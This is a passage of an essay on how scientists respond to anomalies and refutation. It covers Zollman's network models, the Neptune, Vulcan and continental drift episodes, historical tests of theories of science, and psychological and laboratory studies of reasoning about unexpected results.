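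In Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), each simulated scientist uses whichever of two methods seems better to her, then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Suppose the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. In a thousand trials, the new method's expected advantage is one extra success, while chance typically moves the total by about sixteen. A poor early run can therefore lead everyone to drop the better method, and after that nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

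Zollman found that groups in which everyone hears everyone's results settle fastest but go wrong more often. When each scientist hears from only a few others, a misleading result spreads slowly, and someone is likely to still be using the better method when more favourable evidence comes in. His second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), uses research on stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of settling too fast. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain poorly suited to showing bacteria, so its conclusion rested on a faulty auxiliary assumption of the kind Duhem had in mind. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and were right.

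In the second paper, Zollman also examined stubbornness by giving scientists more extreme initial beliefs. Stubbornness helped a well-connected community, because some members kept testing the unpopular method long enough to correct an early mistake. The benefit disappeared when stubborn scientists communicated sparsely, because they disagreed for so long that the group failed to settle on the better method.

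These results do not support a general policy of keeping research groups apart, though they are sometimes taken to. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Sparse communication improved accuracy only when the problem was especially hard, with few scientists, few trials in each round and two methods of nearly equal merit. With more people, more data or a clearer difference, well-connected groups were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner. To use the model to decide how much isolation or stubbornness to encourage, a field would first need to know how large the difference between its methods is, which is usually what its members are trying to find out.

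## Historical cases: Neptune, Mercury and continental drift

Philosophers still argue over two cases that Lakatos contrasted, Uranus and Mercury, whose orbits didn't match Newton's predictions. In both cases astronomers kept Newton's theory and looked for unseen matter. They found Neptune, which explained Uranus's orbit, but found no such matter to explain Mercury's. Geologists in the 1920s instead had to decide whether to accept a new theory, continental drift, and many rejected it, though it later proved largely correct.

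### Uranus and the discovery of Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in March 1781. Astronomers then searched old records and found at least seventeen earlier observations by people who had taken it for a star, which let them follow it around one and a half orbits. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, reports that in 1820 Alexis Bouvard could not fit a single orbit to all the observations. Bouvard discarded the old ones, but his tables still missed some of the newer ones by up to nine arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/60 of an arcminute, or 1/3600 of a degree). Uranus was half an arcminute behind its predicted place by 1832 and two arcminutes behind by 1844, although astronomers expected errors of only a few arcseconds.

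Astronomers proposed many explanations for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier complained that people had "simply followed the inclination of their imagination" (quoted in Berche and Medina, 2024, *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*). *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the candidates. Bouvard blamed the early observers, but new observations also failed to match the predictions. If a comet had knocked Uranus into a new orbit around the time of its discovery, a single ellipse should have fitted all later observations, and none did. Neither a massive moon nor a resisting fluid in space could explain the data, which covered more than a century. The remaining candidates were an unknown planet and a law of gravity that changed slightly at great distances, which George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was at first inclined to favour.

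Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravitation. He subtracted the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn from Uranus's motion and worked backwards from the remainder to a planet that would produce it. A heavy, distant planet and a lighter, closer one would have had much the same effect, so he had to assume a distance. He used the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern that the known planets happened to fit, which put the next planet at about 38 times the earth's distance from the sun. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look for the planet at a predicted position. That night Galle read out the stars in the area while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. Just after midnight they found one that was not on the chart, less than a degree from the predicted position, and by the next night it had moved.

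Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position correctly but got its orbit wrong. He calculated a mean distance from the sun of 36 times the earth's, a period of 217 years and about twice Neptune's actual mass. The true distance is 30 times the earth's, and the true period is 165 years. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a "happy accident". Krajnović disagrees, because Le Verrier's calculated orbit was elongated and ran close to Neptune's around the time of the discovery, as it had to in order to account for Uranus's motion. Duhem's problem has a counterpart for successful predictions. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's position succeeded although one of the assumptions behind it, the Titius-Bode rule, was false.

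Popper called the motion of Uranus a "prima facie falsification" of Newton's theory that a lucky auxiliary assumption turned into a success. Bamford thinks it was not even a prima facie falsification. Astronomers had assumed for convenience that nothing unknown was pulling on Uranus, and nobody had tested this by searching beyond it. Good observers had recorded Uranus as a star for ninety years, and it is brighter than Neptune, so there was little reason to think that someone would already have found another planet further out. In the Bayesian account of blame, the assumption that nothing unknown was pulling on Uranus started with a low probability and so deserved most of the suspicion. John Couch Adams, who had made a similar calculation in England without publishing it, said the law of gravitation was "too firmly established" to doubt until every other hypothesis had failed.

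Uranus overtook Neptune around 1822, when the pull between them was strongest. Bamford also imagines Uranus half an orbit further back, so that astronomers would have noticed the discrepancy in its motion only late in the century. By 1890 astronomers had found around 300 minor planets, most of them much fainter than Neptune, so they would hardly have missed a large planet. Failure to find a planet that explained the discrepancy would then have counted far more heavily against Newton's theory.

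### Mercury and Vulcan

Le Verrier published his full theory of Mercury in 1859. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, slowly moves round the sky. By Berche and Medina's modern figures, it moves 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from the earth. The slow change in the direction of the earth's axis accounts for 5,026 of these, and the pull of the other planets for about 532. Newton's theory leaves the remaining 43 or so unexplained. Le Verrier's figure for this excess was 38, which the American astronomer Simon Newcomb corrected to 43 in 1882.

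*A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) shows that Le Verrier saw problems with using a single unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, as he had used Neptune to explain Uranus's. A single planet at about a sixth of the earth's distance from the sun would need roughly Mercury's mass, and it would outshine Mercury. He asked how astronomers could have missed such an object during total eclipses or when it crossed the face of the sun. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely.

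Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a small dark spot cross the sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, was convinced, and calculated an orbit for the new planet, which became known as Vulcan. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) notes that Le Verrier admitted the object was too light to disturb Mercury by the required amount. He still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877.

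Observers looked for Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 and found nothing. At the eclipse of July 1878, James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, reported two unknown objects from Wyoming, and Lewis Swift reported one from Denver. Their positions did not match after both men corrected their measurements, so either there were several new planets or, more likely, neither man had seen one. Christian Peters, a bitter rival of Watson's, argued that Watson had marked his positions too roughly to distinguish new planets from two known stars in Cancer. Watson was not persuaded, and he spent several thousand dollars of his own money on an underground telescope for finding Vulcan in daylight. He died before it was finished, and his successor completed it but never saw any stars through it.

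The Lick Observatory in California settled the matter with cameras built for the purpose. Clouds and dust spoiled most of its results in 1901 and 1905, but in 1908 Lick astronomer Charles Perrine photographed 300 stars near the eclipsed sun, down to the ninth magnitude, and identified them all.

In 1894 Asaph Hall had tried changing the law of gravity instead. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2 + d) rather than 1/r^2, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πd radians in each revolution. Hall chose d = 0.00000016, which gives Mercury, with its 415 revolutions a century, the missing 43 arcseconds. But the turn per revolution is the same for an orbit of any size. The moon goes round the earth more than 1,300 times a century, so Hall's law would turn its orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds or so, and astronomers knew the moon's motion too well to accept that. Hugo von Seeliger proposed clouds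 of fine particles around the sun, which satisfied Newcomb that Newton's law could be kept.

Einstein found the answer in November 1915. In general relativity, Mercury's orbit turns in each revolution by

6πGM / (c²p) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light and p a length that describes the size and shape of the orbit, about 55.5 million kilometres for Mercury. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 a century. Hall had picked his exponent to fit Mercury. Einstein had nothing to pick, since every quantity in the formula was already known from other measurements, and so the agreement counted for a good deal even though the anomaly was more than fifty years old. He also predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds, the effect that Eddington and his colleagues reported in 1919. Some astronomers still hedged.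 A note of 1923, *Search for Intramercurial Bodies*, mentions Seeliger's particles alongside Einstein's theory as two explanations that made an inner planet unnecessary.

### Whether anyone could have told the two cases apart

An astronomer in 1859 had good reasons to think the prediction of Vulcan less likely to succeed than the prediction of Neptune had been. Le Verrier had told Galle where to point his telescope, and one night was enough to check. For Mercury, he could at first only ask people to keep watching the sun for small spots. Astronomers had also been looking at the sky near the sun during eclipses for centuries, whereas the region beyond Uranus had been dark and unexplored. Le Verrier had made this second point himself before Lescarbault's letter changed his mind.

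On the other hand, Le Verrier's method had already led to the famous prediction of Neptune. Bamford says that success with one anomaly is a sensible reason to treat the next similar one the same way, which seems right. Nobody could have known in 1859 that Newton's law of gravity was wrong. Even in 1908, when astronomers had almost ruled out Vulcan, Seeliger's particles were still a possible explanation, and the one precise alternative to Newton's law had failed to account for the moon's motion.

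Popper's ban on ad hoc adjustments would not have distinguished Neptune from Vulcan either. *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* (2026) observes that people now present Neptune as a great prediction and Vulcan as an ad hoc hypothesis, which suggests that they apply the label once they know that astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan. By Popper's definition neither was ad hoc, because both gave observers something new to look for. The same work calls the neutrino "certainly" ad hoc because Wolfgang Pauli proposed it in 1930 to save the conservation of energy, yet physicists later detected it. Contemporaries had better grounds for complaint about Seeliger's particles. A camera could rule out a planet but could not record matter that fine, so replacing Vulcan with the particles made the Newtonian explanation harder to test. Sheehan and Misch think the change did little more than hide the problem.

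The Mercury story fits Kuhn's claim that scientists keep a damaged theory until they have a rival, but it fits his idea of a crisis much less well. Astronomers knew about the anomaly for 56 years, and there is little sign that it made them lose confidence in Newton's theory. The rival came from physicists who were trying to make gravity consistent with relativity. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts the argument over how to do this among Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström, Einstein and others. Einstein had written to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, but he did not need a crisis in astronomy to prompt his work.

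Astronomers lost fairly little by sticking with Newton's theory in this case. They wasted some eclipses and Watson wasted his money, but Newtonian calculations still worked for nearly everything else. If they had dropped the theory in 1859, they would have had nothing to replace it with.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in a 1915 book that all the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since moved apart. Part of his case was that the coastlines of Africa and South America seem to fit together. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that he was also trying to reconcile two bodies of evidence. Fossils and rocks on distant continents were so alike that the land must once have been connected. The usual explanation was that the land in between had sunk to become ocean floor as the earth cooled and shrank.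 But gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material below, so they could not have sunk. If the continents had been joined and the land between them had not sunk, they must have moved sideways.

The reaction to Wegener's theory was often savage. William Berryman Scott, president of the American Philosophical Society, called it "utter, damned rot". But at least one objection was sound. Wegener suggested that the earth's rotation or the pull of the tides might drive the continents. Experts attacked this explanation at a New York meeting in 1926, and Discover's *Continental Drift* grants that they were right to find it unconvincing. The physicist James Trefil lists two main arguments against Wegener, the lack of a mechanism and doubt about whether his data supported him.

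Oreskes rejects the textbook story that geologists dismissed drift because it had no mechanism. Several people proposed mechanisms. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that heat from radioactive elements periodically melted the layer beneath the continents. In Britain, Arthur Holmes argued that the same heat drives slow currents in the rock of the mantle, which carry the continents along. Critics replied that earthquake waves show the earth is solid. Holmes answered that rock can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under steady pressure. Scandinavia, which is still rising after losing its ice sheets, showed that rock does flow, at least vertically. Geologists at the time read Holmes widely, and his currents are close to what geologists accept today, but American opposition hardly softened.

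The objection to Wegener's forces may be a good one, but it does not explain why people kept rejecting drift after Holmes. Oreskes attributes this to what American geologists already believed. They held that a good scientist considers several hypotheses at once and works up from observations, and Wegener seemed to have started with his answer. They reconstructed past climates by assuming that the present is a reliable guide to the past, an assumption that drifting continents made much less safe. They also favored John Henry Pratt's account of why mountains float, in which mountains stand high because the rock under them is lighter. In the account by Airy, the Astronomer Royal of the Neptune story, they stand high because the crust under them is thicker. American surveyors had used Pratt's model to predict gravity across the United States with great precision. Drift would squeeze and thicken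 the crust, which did not fit Pratt's model, so the geologists kept the model and rejected drift.

Only the third of these is an objection based on evidence, and it was weaker than it looked. The surveyors' success showed that the crust floats, but it did not rule out Airy's version. The surveyors had come to treat an assumption that worked well as an established fact.

The extent to which resistance to continental drift was American is disputed. Pellegrini (2019) cites a historian who attributed it to "American chauvinism and recalcitrance". But the British geologist Philip Lake accused Wegener of advocating a cause instead of seeking the truth, and an Austrian climatologist wrote of Wegener's "delirious ravings". Historians have tended to credit the 1926 meeting with turning American opinion against drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed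 drift at length. It also denies that the papers given at the meeting justified rejecting every form of drift.

In 1933, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama had once linked the continents, allowing animals to cross, and had then subsided. Their only evidence for these strips was the fossils that the strips were supposed to explain. This was a clear ad hoc adjustment, and American geologists widely accepted it. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a large collection of new evidence for drift, but it had little effect in North America. Following Popper's rules would have done some good here, because geologists would have had to treat the fossils as an open problem.

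The question of continental drift was settled with the help of magnetism in rocks, not by going back over the fossils. Some rocks preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time they formed, and in the 1950s two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, used such rocks to study the field's history. They found that rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents could have shifted, and at first most geophysicists thought the poles had. But if only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent should indicate the same ancient pole. By the late 1950s, comparisons with India and Australia showed that they didn't, which suggested that the continents had moved.

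The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea, proposing that currents in the mantle pull the sea floor apart at mid-ocean ridges and drag it down again at deep trenches. Others had found that the earth's magnetic field repeatedly reverses. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, combined the two ideas to predict that the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed rock, because new rock at a ridge is magnetized by the earth's field at the time and then moves away on either side. The last full reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so if a ridge spreads by two centimetres a year on each side, the sea floor's magnetism should switch about sixteen kilometres from the ridge on both sides. The US Navy had paid for large magnetic surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and by 1966 scientists had found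 the stripes in the data. In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker showed that rigid plates turning on a sphere could describe the movements of the whole crust. Most earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s, too soon for much of the change to be explained by Max Planck's remark that opponents of a new theory eventually die out.

This part of the story is close to Popper's ideal. Vine, Matthews and Morley made a risky prediction, and it succeeded, though the fixed-continent view gave no reason to expect the result. The earlier part does not fit Kuhn's account well. According to Oreskes, three separate lines of evidence had refuted the theory of a shrinking earth by the early twentieth century, but geologists carried on mapping, surveying and arguing without an agreed replacement until the 1960s.

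It is less clear that geologists should have accepted drift in 1930. Plate tectonics has since confirmed most of the evidence that Wegener and du Toit presented, but that does not mean the evidence was compelling at the time. It was defensible to wait, but not to call the theory unscientific and invent land bridges to avoid it, because doing so discouraged people from working on an idea that at least a few of them should have pursued. Even so, the decisive data came mainly from people with other aims, who were studying the magnetic field or helping the navy.

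### A systematic test of theories of scientific change

Three episodes are a small sample, and philosophers had chosen the first two because they make good illustrations. In the 1980s the historian Arthur Donovan and the philosophers Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan complained that Kuhn, Lakatos and others had based their theories on history but never properly tested them against it. They brought together a large group to run those tests and published the results in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988).

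Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, describes the method Laudan, Laudan and Donovan used. They broke down the writings of Kuhn, Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and Larry Laudan into separate factual claims. Popper appeared mainly as one of the philosophers these four were arguing against. To make the claims comparable, Laudan, Laudan and Donovan restated them in neutral language, using "guiding assumptions" for paradigms and the hard cores of research programmes. Kuhn's view of anomalies, for example, became the claim that scientists will leave empirical difficulties unresolved for years without giving up their guiding assumptions. They then asked specialists to compare selected claims with particular episodes, including Galileo's support for Copernicus, Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether, and the theory that vortices carry the planets round.

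They expected detailed discussion to lead people to refine the claims more often than to accept or reject them outright, and this seems to be largely what happened. Perry credits the project's contributors with clarifying and modifying many of the claims when they had trouble applying them. That is useful work, but a claim reworded to fit one case still needs to be tested on a new one.

The case of Mercury supports the claim that scientists give up guiding assumptions only when they have others to adopt. In geology, the same historical facts can support or contradict the claim, depending on what one counts as the guiding assumptions. If they include the shrinking earth, the claim is false, because geologists gave that idea up with no agreed successor. If they are the idea that continents are fixed, the claim is true, because most American geologists held on to it until plate tectonics arrived.

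In *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, Cushing (1989) liked the idea of testing such theories against history but doubted the value of checking a huge list of separate claims taken from a few philosophers. The claim about unresolved difficulties, for example, is part of Kuhn's larger argument about when patience is reasonable and what ends it. If the claim fails on its own, it is not obvious how much of his theory fails with it. Duhem's problem therefore applies to theories of science as well as to scientific theories. Donovan and the Laudans also tested the claims by deducing consequences and checking them, arguing that this method has worked well in science, so anyone who doubts that physics works that way has the same reason to doubt their test.

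Perry reports further objections from the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who thought the most powerful scientific methods nearly always depend on the field and the problem. If so, a search for rules that hold across all of science will find only weak ones. Perry's own complaints are more practical. The project drew its cases from the physical sciences and assigned each one to a single author, who already had the claims in mind when starting to read.

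### What case histories cannot show

A single well-documented case could refute Kuhn's claim that scientists never abandon a framework without another to adopt. But most of the interesting claims are about how often something happens, and individual cases help much less with those. Neptune and Vulcan show that keeping a theory in trouble can succeed or fail, but not which is more common. That would require a list of all the theories that ran into stubborn anomalies, including those that quietly recovered and those that lingered until everyone lost interest. Nobody has such a list. Historians write about episodes that ended in a discovery or a revolution, and they can't yet describe the downfall of a wrong framework that is still accepted today.

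Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe the choices. Schuchert and Willis look foolish now partly because the continents turned out to move. If the continents had turned out to be fixed, textbooks might describe the two men as level-headed geologists, although their evidence would have been just as weak.

The participants' accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable either. After the discovery of Neptune, Airy said that he had regarded a technical question about Uranus's distance from the sun as a crucial test of the new-planet hypothesis. He told a colleague that the survival of the law of gravity had depended on it. This is very much the attitude Popper wanted scientists to have. But Bamford found that Airy had not waited for the answer before expressing confidence in the hypothesis. Airy put the question to Le Verrier on 26 June 1846 and received the answer on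 1 July. On 29 June, he told a meeting at Greenwich that there was an "extreme probability" of soon finding a new planet.

The Greenwich papers on Neptune were missing for more than thirty years, until they turned up in Chile in 1999 among the belongings of an astronomer who had denied having them. According to Krajnović, they helped undermine the traditional British account, in which Adams predicted the planet's position months before Le Verrier. For a century and a half, anyone who used Neptune to test a theory of science had relied on a version of events that the participants had helped shape.

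## Experiments and laboratory observation: how people handle unexpected results

Psychologists can watch people decide what a failed prediction means, whereas historians usually learn about the failure long after that decision. Some psychologists give volunteers a puzzle in which the obvious first idea is wrong, and others record scientists discussing their own data. The two methods seem to give opposite answers, but part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted in each.

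### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, wanted to know whether intelligent adults would try to refute their own ideas, as Popper recommended. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

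One first-year student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24 and then 1, 3, 5. All of these fitted, so she announced that each number is two more than the last. Wason told her she was wrong. She tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. This was wrong too. After 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6, she announced that the two gaps are the same, which is almost the same rule in different words. Next she tried 12, 8, 4, which did not fit, and announced that one adds a fixed number each time. She then tried 1, 4, 9, and after 17 minutes she had the answer. Every earlier set had equal gaps, so none could have shown her that equal gaps were unnecessary.

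Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried an average of eight sets, compared with fewer than four for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases. But ten of the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule got it right on their second attempt.

The task mainly shows how people choose their tests, though it is often cited as proof that we ignore contrary evidence. Most of these students had no contrary evidence until Wason told them their rule was wrong. Someone who believes the rule is "add two" and tries only sets that go up by two will never see a failure, because all such sets are increasing.

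### When testing positive cases is sound

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha thought even the students' choice of tests was more sensible than it looked. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), they call it a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where the hypothesis says the property of interest will be present. Whether such a test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", the student's fourth set, 1, 3, 5, would have refuted "add two" immediately. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted "add two", since any set that breaks "add two" also breaks that rule.

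In many real problems, positive tests are the more likely of the two to reveal an error. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out an equally large share, though not exactly the right cases. Then:

chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis = chance that a negative test does × (1 − t) ÷ t

Positive tests are therefore better whenever the property belongs to fewer than half of the cases. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 50 are ill. If she examines someone the hypothesis picks out, she has an even chance of finding a mistake. The other 9,900 people include the 50 ill people the hypothesis missed, but she would have to examine about 200 people to find one.

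The 2-4-6 task is unusual because the first guess, numbers that go up by two, is far narrower than the actual rule, any increasing numbers. About one in six sets of three numbers drawn from a large range is increasing, but hardly any go up by exactly two. Popper asked scientists to choose the tests most likely to refute their theories, which is not the same as testing cases the theory excludes. The students did not break his rules by testing sets that fit their guess, though they were too confident after three or four such tests.

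Klayman and Ha also describe a version in which Ryan Tweney and his colleagues changed only the labels, calling increasing sets DAX and all others MED. Students ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it.

### Students who do see contrary results

In a 1977 study, Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney asked students to discover the laws of a computer-simulated universe by running experiments. According to *How Scientists Reason* (1994), by Lisa Baker, then a master's student at McGill University, most students who obtained unambiguous contrary evidence changed to a new hypothesis, "just as Popper said they should". A year later the same researchers made the universe more complex, and most students kept their hypotheses despite contrary results. Kevin Dunbar, Baker's supervisor, re-examined the data from the second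 study and found that some students had revised their hypotheses or dropped them for a while, which the original analysis had not counted as using the evidence.

The possibility of error also makes people slower to accept a refutation. Michael Gorman told students working on a rule-discovery task that some of the answers they received might be wrong, although all were correct. Students he had told to try to disprove their ideas then found the rule less often. They attributed contrary answers to error and spent time double-checking. In nearly all real research, any refutation may be a mistake, which makes Popper's advice harder to follow.

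Clark Chinn and William Brewer used psychological experiments and the history of science to identify seven responses to anomalous data. People may ignore the data, reject them and give a reason, declare them irrelevant to the theory, or set them aside to explain later. They may also reinterpret the data to fit the theory, change a minor part of the theory, or give it up, which is the only one of the seven that is falsification. The astronomers Kuhn describes set aside the motion of the moon's perigee for decades, and scientists in Lakatos's research programmes keep a theory going by changing minor parts of it.

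Chinn and Brewer also tested the effect of prior commitment. They gave some students a lot of evidence that a meteor killed the dinosaurs, then gave all the students evidence that seemed to undermine the theory. The first group was less likely to abandon it, which is reasonable, since they had seen more evidence in its favour.

### Judging the same methods by their results

Other experiments test whether people apply a stricter standard to results they dislike. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another.

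Jonathan Koehler found the same tendency in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). He first gave graduate students in the sciences fictitious research reports, then surveyed practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged a study to be better when they agreed with its result. The bias was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

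Koehler thought this might be partly defensible. If a new study conflicts with a well-supported belief, the study is more likely to contain a hidden mistake, much as Prout's supporters had some reason to suspect the chlorine measurements. But while that justifies doubting the result, it doesn't justify reviewers in criticizing a method they would have praised if the result had gone the other way, and such criticism gives the author nothing to fix.

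Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) used a simulation to measure how people combine prior theory with data in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*. They told 32 students about a red pill that might make people happy. In some cases they described a plausible mechanism, such as an effect on serotonin in the brain. In others they said only that the pill stopped bacteria from growing, and in the rest they gave no mechanism. The students then saw 40 patients one at a time and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. In the strong data, happiness was 70 percentage points more common with the red pill than with a blue one; in the weak data, the difference was 30 points.

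Strong data raised the ratings by 2.03 points more than weak data when the mechanism was plausible, but by only 1.27 points more when it was implausible. After all 40 patients, this difference between the mechanisms was no longer statistically significant. The students also gave a lot of weight to disappointing data about a plausible pill after only a few patients, but were slower to believe good data about an implausible one.

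The data mattered much more to the students than the theory did. The effect size, measured by partial eta squared (the share of the variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside), was 0.90 for the strength of the data and 0.41 for the plausibility of the mechanism. So the students discounted surprising evidence only briefly and did not ignore it.

### Recording laboratory meetings

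Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university. He found weekly laboratory meetings a better source than interviews and notebooks. The scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed, but at the meetings researchers presented new results and colleagues argued about them aloud. Dunbar interviewed each presenter beforehand about what they expected, recorded the meeting, and interviewed the presenter again afterwards.

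Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues analysed twelve meetings from three laboratories that studied bacteria, parasites and viruses. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, of which 223 (53 per cent) were not what they had predicted. They usually went straight to the next planned experiment after an expected result, but looked for causes after an unexpected one. At first they nearly always blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature.

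| | Results | Scientists blamed the method | Scientists offered a theoretical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the unexpected result first appeared | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| When it appeared again | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

The rows describe different sets of results, and those that came up again were more likely to be real. But even if the 51 results in the second row include all 27 that the scientists explained theoretically at the start, they must have changed their minds about at least 24 others.

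The scientists' early suspicion of the method was reasonable. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 70, almost half, did not recur. Some may have disappeared because the follow-up used a modified method, but the scientists also told the interviewers that experimental mistakes were common. A Bayesian would also blame the method first when methods are that unreliable.

The scientists' treatment of expected results is harder to defend. A faulty procedure can produce the predicted answer by accident, and a laboratory that re-examines only unexpected results will miss such errors. The scientists also did not follow up 69 unexpected results. Some were probably trivial, but nobody can say how many were errors and how many were missed discoveries.

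Colleagues made it harder for a presenter to settle on a convenient interpretation. At one meeting of the HIV laboratory, a researcher drew eleven conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or threw out seven of those conclusions. According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar told a conference that he had never seen scientists suddenly propose a theory because of one unexpected finding, and that they did so when they saw a pattern.

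### An immunology laboratory, two astronomers and a physicist

As part of Dunbar's project, Baker studied four meetings of an immunology laboratory. This laboratory had 22 postdoctoral researchers, whereas the three laboratories above had three or four each, so it is a separate sample, although the same research team collected it. The two presenters reported on 70 experimental conditions. Of these, 27 gave unexpected results and 22 gave expected ones. The other 21 were mostly exploratory, with no prediction to compare them with.

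Dunbar's chapter covers the same four meetings but counts 18 unexpected findings, nine fewer than Baker's. The difference is probably the nine findings for which Baker could not identify a prior hypothesis, since Dunbar lists nine more exploratory findings than she does. Among results that had a prediction, the unexpected share is therefore 55 per cent by her count and 45 per cent by his. It is safer to say "about half" than "more than half", at least for this laboratory.

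The group took the unexpected findings seriously. Other members broke in with a question or comment 176 times about unexpected findings and 23 times about expected ones. Baker also divided the discussion into stretches of reasoning and classified them by aim. When discussing unexpected findings, the scientists tried to build a theory in 161 stretches and to explain the result away in 18. They proposed new hypotheses for 14 of the 27 findings.

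This seems to conflict with the 88 per cent of first explanations that blamed the method because the two studies counted different things. Fugelsang and colleagues classified the first explanation of each finding. Baker counted all the reasoning, so a finding that the group discussed for half an hour carried far more weight than one that somebody dismissed in a sentence. Attention was very uneven, and between four and ten findings received most of it.

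The scientists paid more attention to unexpected findings that contradicted their current hypothesis. They formed new hypotheses for eight of the ten contradictory findings, but for only four of the eight that were merely larger or smaller than expected. The two contradictory findings that did not lead to new hypotheses both came from control conditions, while all six from outside the controls did. Baker warned that neglecting a surprising control result can backfire, because the result may mean that the whole experiment failed.

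In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton looked at scientists outside formal meetings. They filmed 53 minutes of two astronomers examining images of a ring-shaped galaxy and 15 minutes of a physicist checking a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. About a third of the features the astronomers remarked on were anomalous, as were four of the physicist's nine. While the same image was on the screen, the astronomers returned to each anomaly 7.4 times on average and to each expected feature 1.7 times. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2.

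The astronomers were particularly bothered by a patch of dense gas in which no stars seemed to be forming. They tried several explanations and then gave up. "Can't ignore it", one said, and the other suggested that they "gloss over it". But they were still proposing explanations about twenty minutes after they first noticed the patch. The physicist was more protective of his model. When a peak that it predicted did not appear, he changed the scale of the picture until he could see it. He may well have been right, but he would probably not have changed the scale to remove a peak that he expected.

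These observations cover only three people, so they can't establish how common the behaviour is. But the physicist worked alone, so the behaviour doesn't require a group of critical colleagues.

### Why students and scientists seem to differ

One possible explanation, that scientists are simply better reasoners, has limited support. In *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, Dingledine (2018) gave 44 scientists puzzles about chance that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had given to undergraduates more than forty years before. One was whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60 per cent of newborns were boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. Only 41 per cent of the scientists got it right, compared with 20 per cent of the undergraduates. On another puzzle, scientists and students gave nearly identical answers. These puzzles don't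 test how people respond to a refutation, but the results give little reason to think that a scientific career corrects general errors in reasoning. Trickett and colleagues also cite work by Mahoney and Bobby DeMonbreun in which scientists doing abstract tasks seemed to favour confirming evidence, much as students do.

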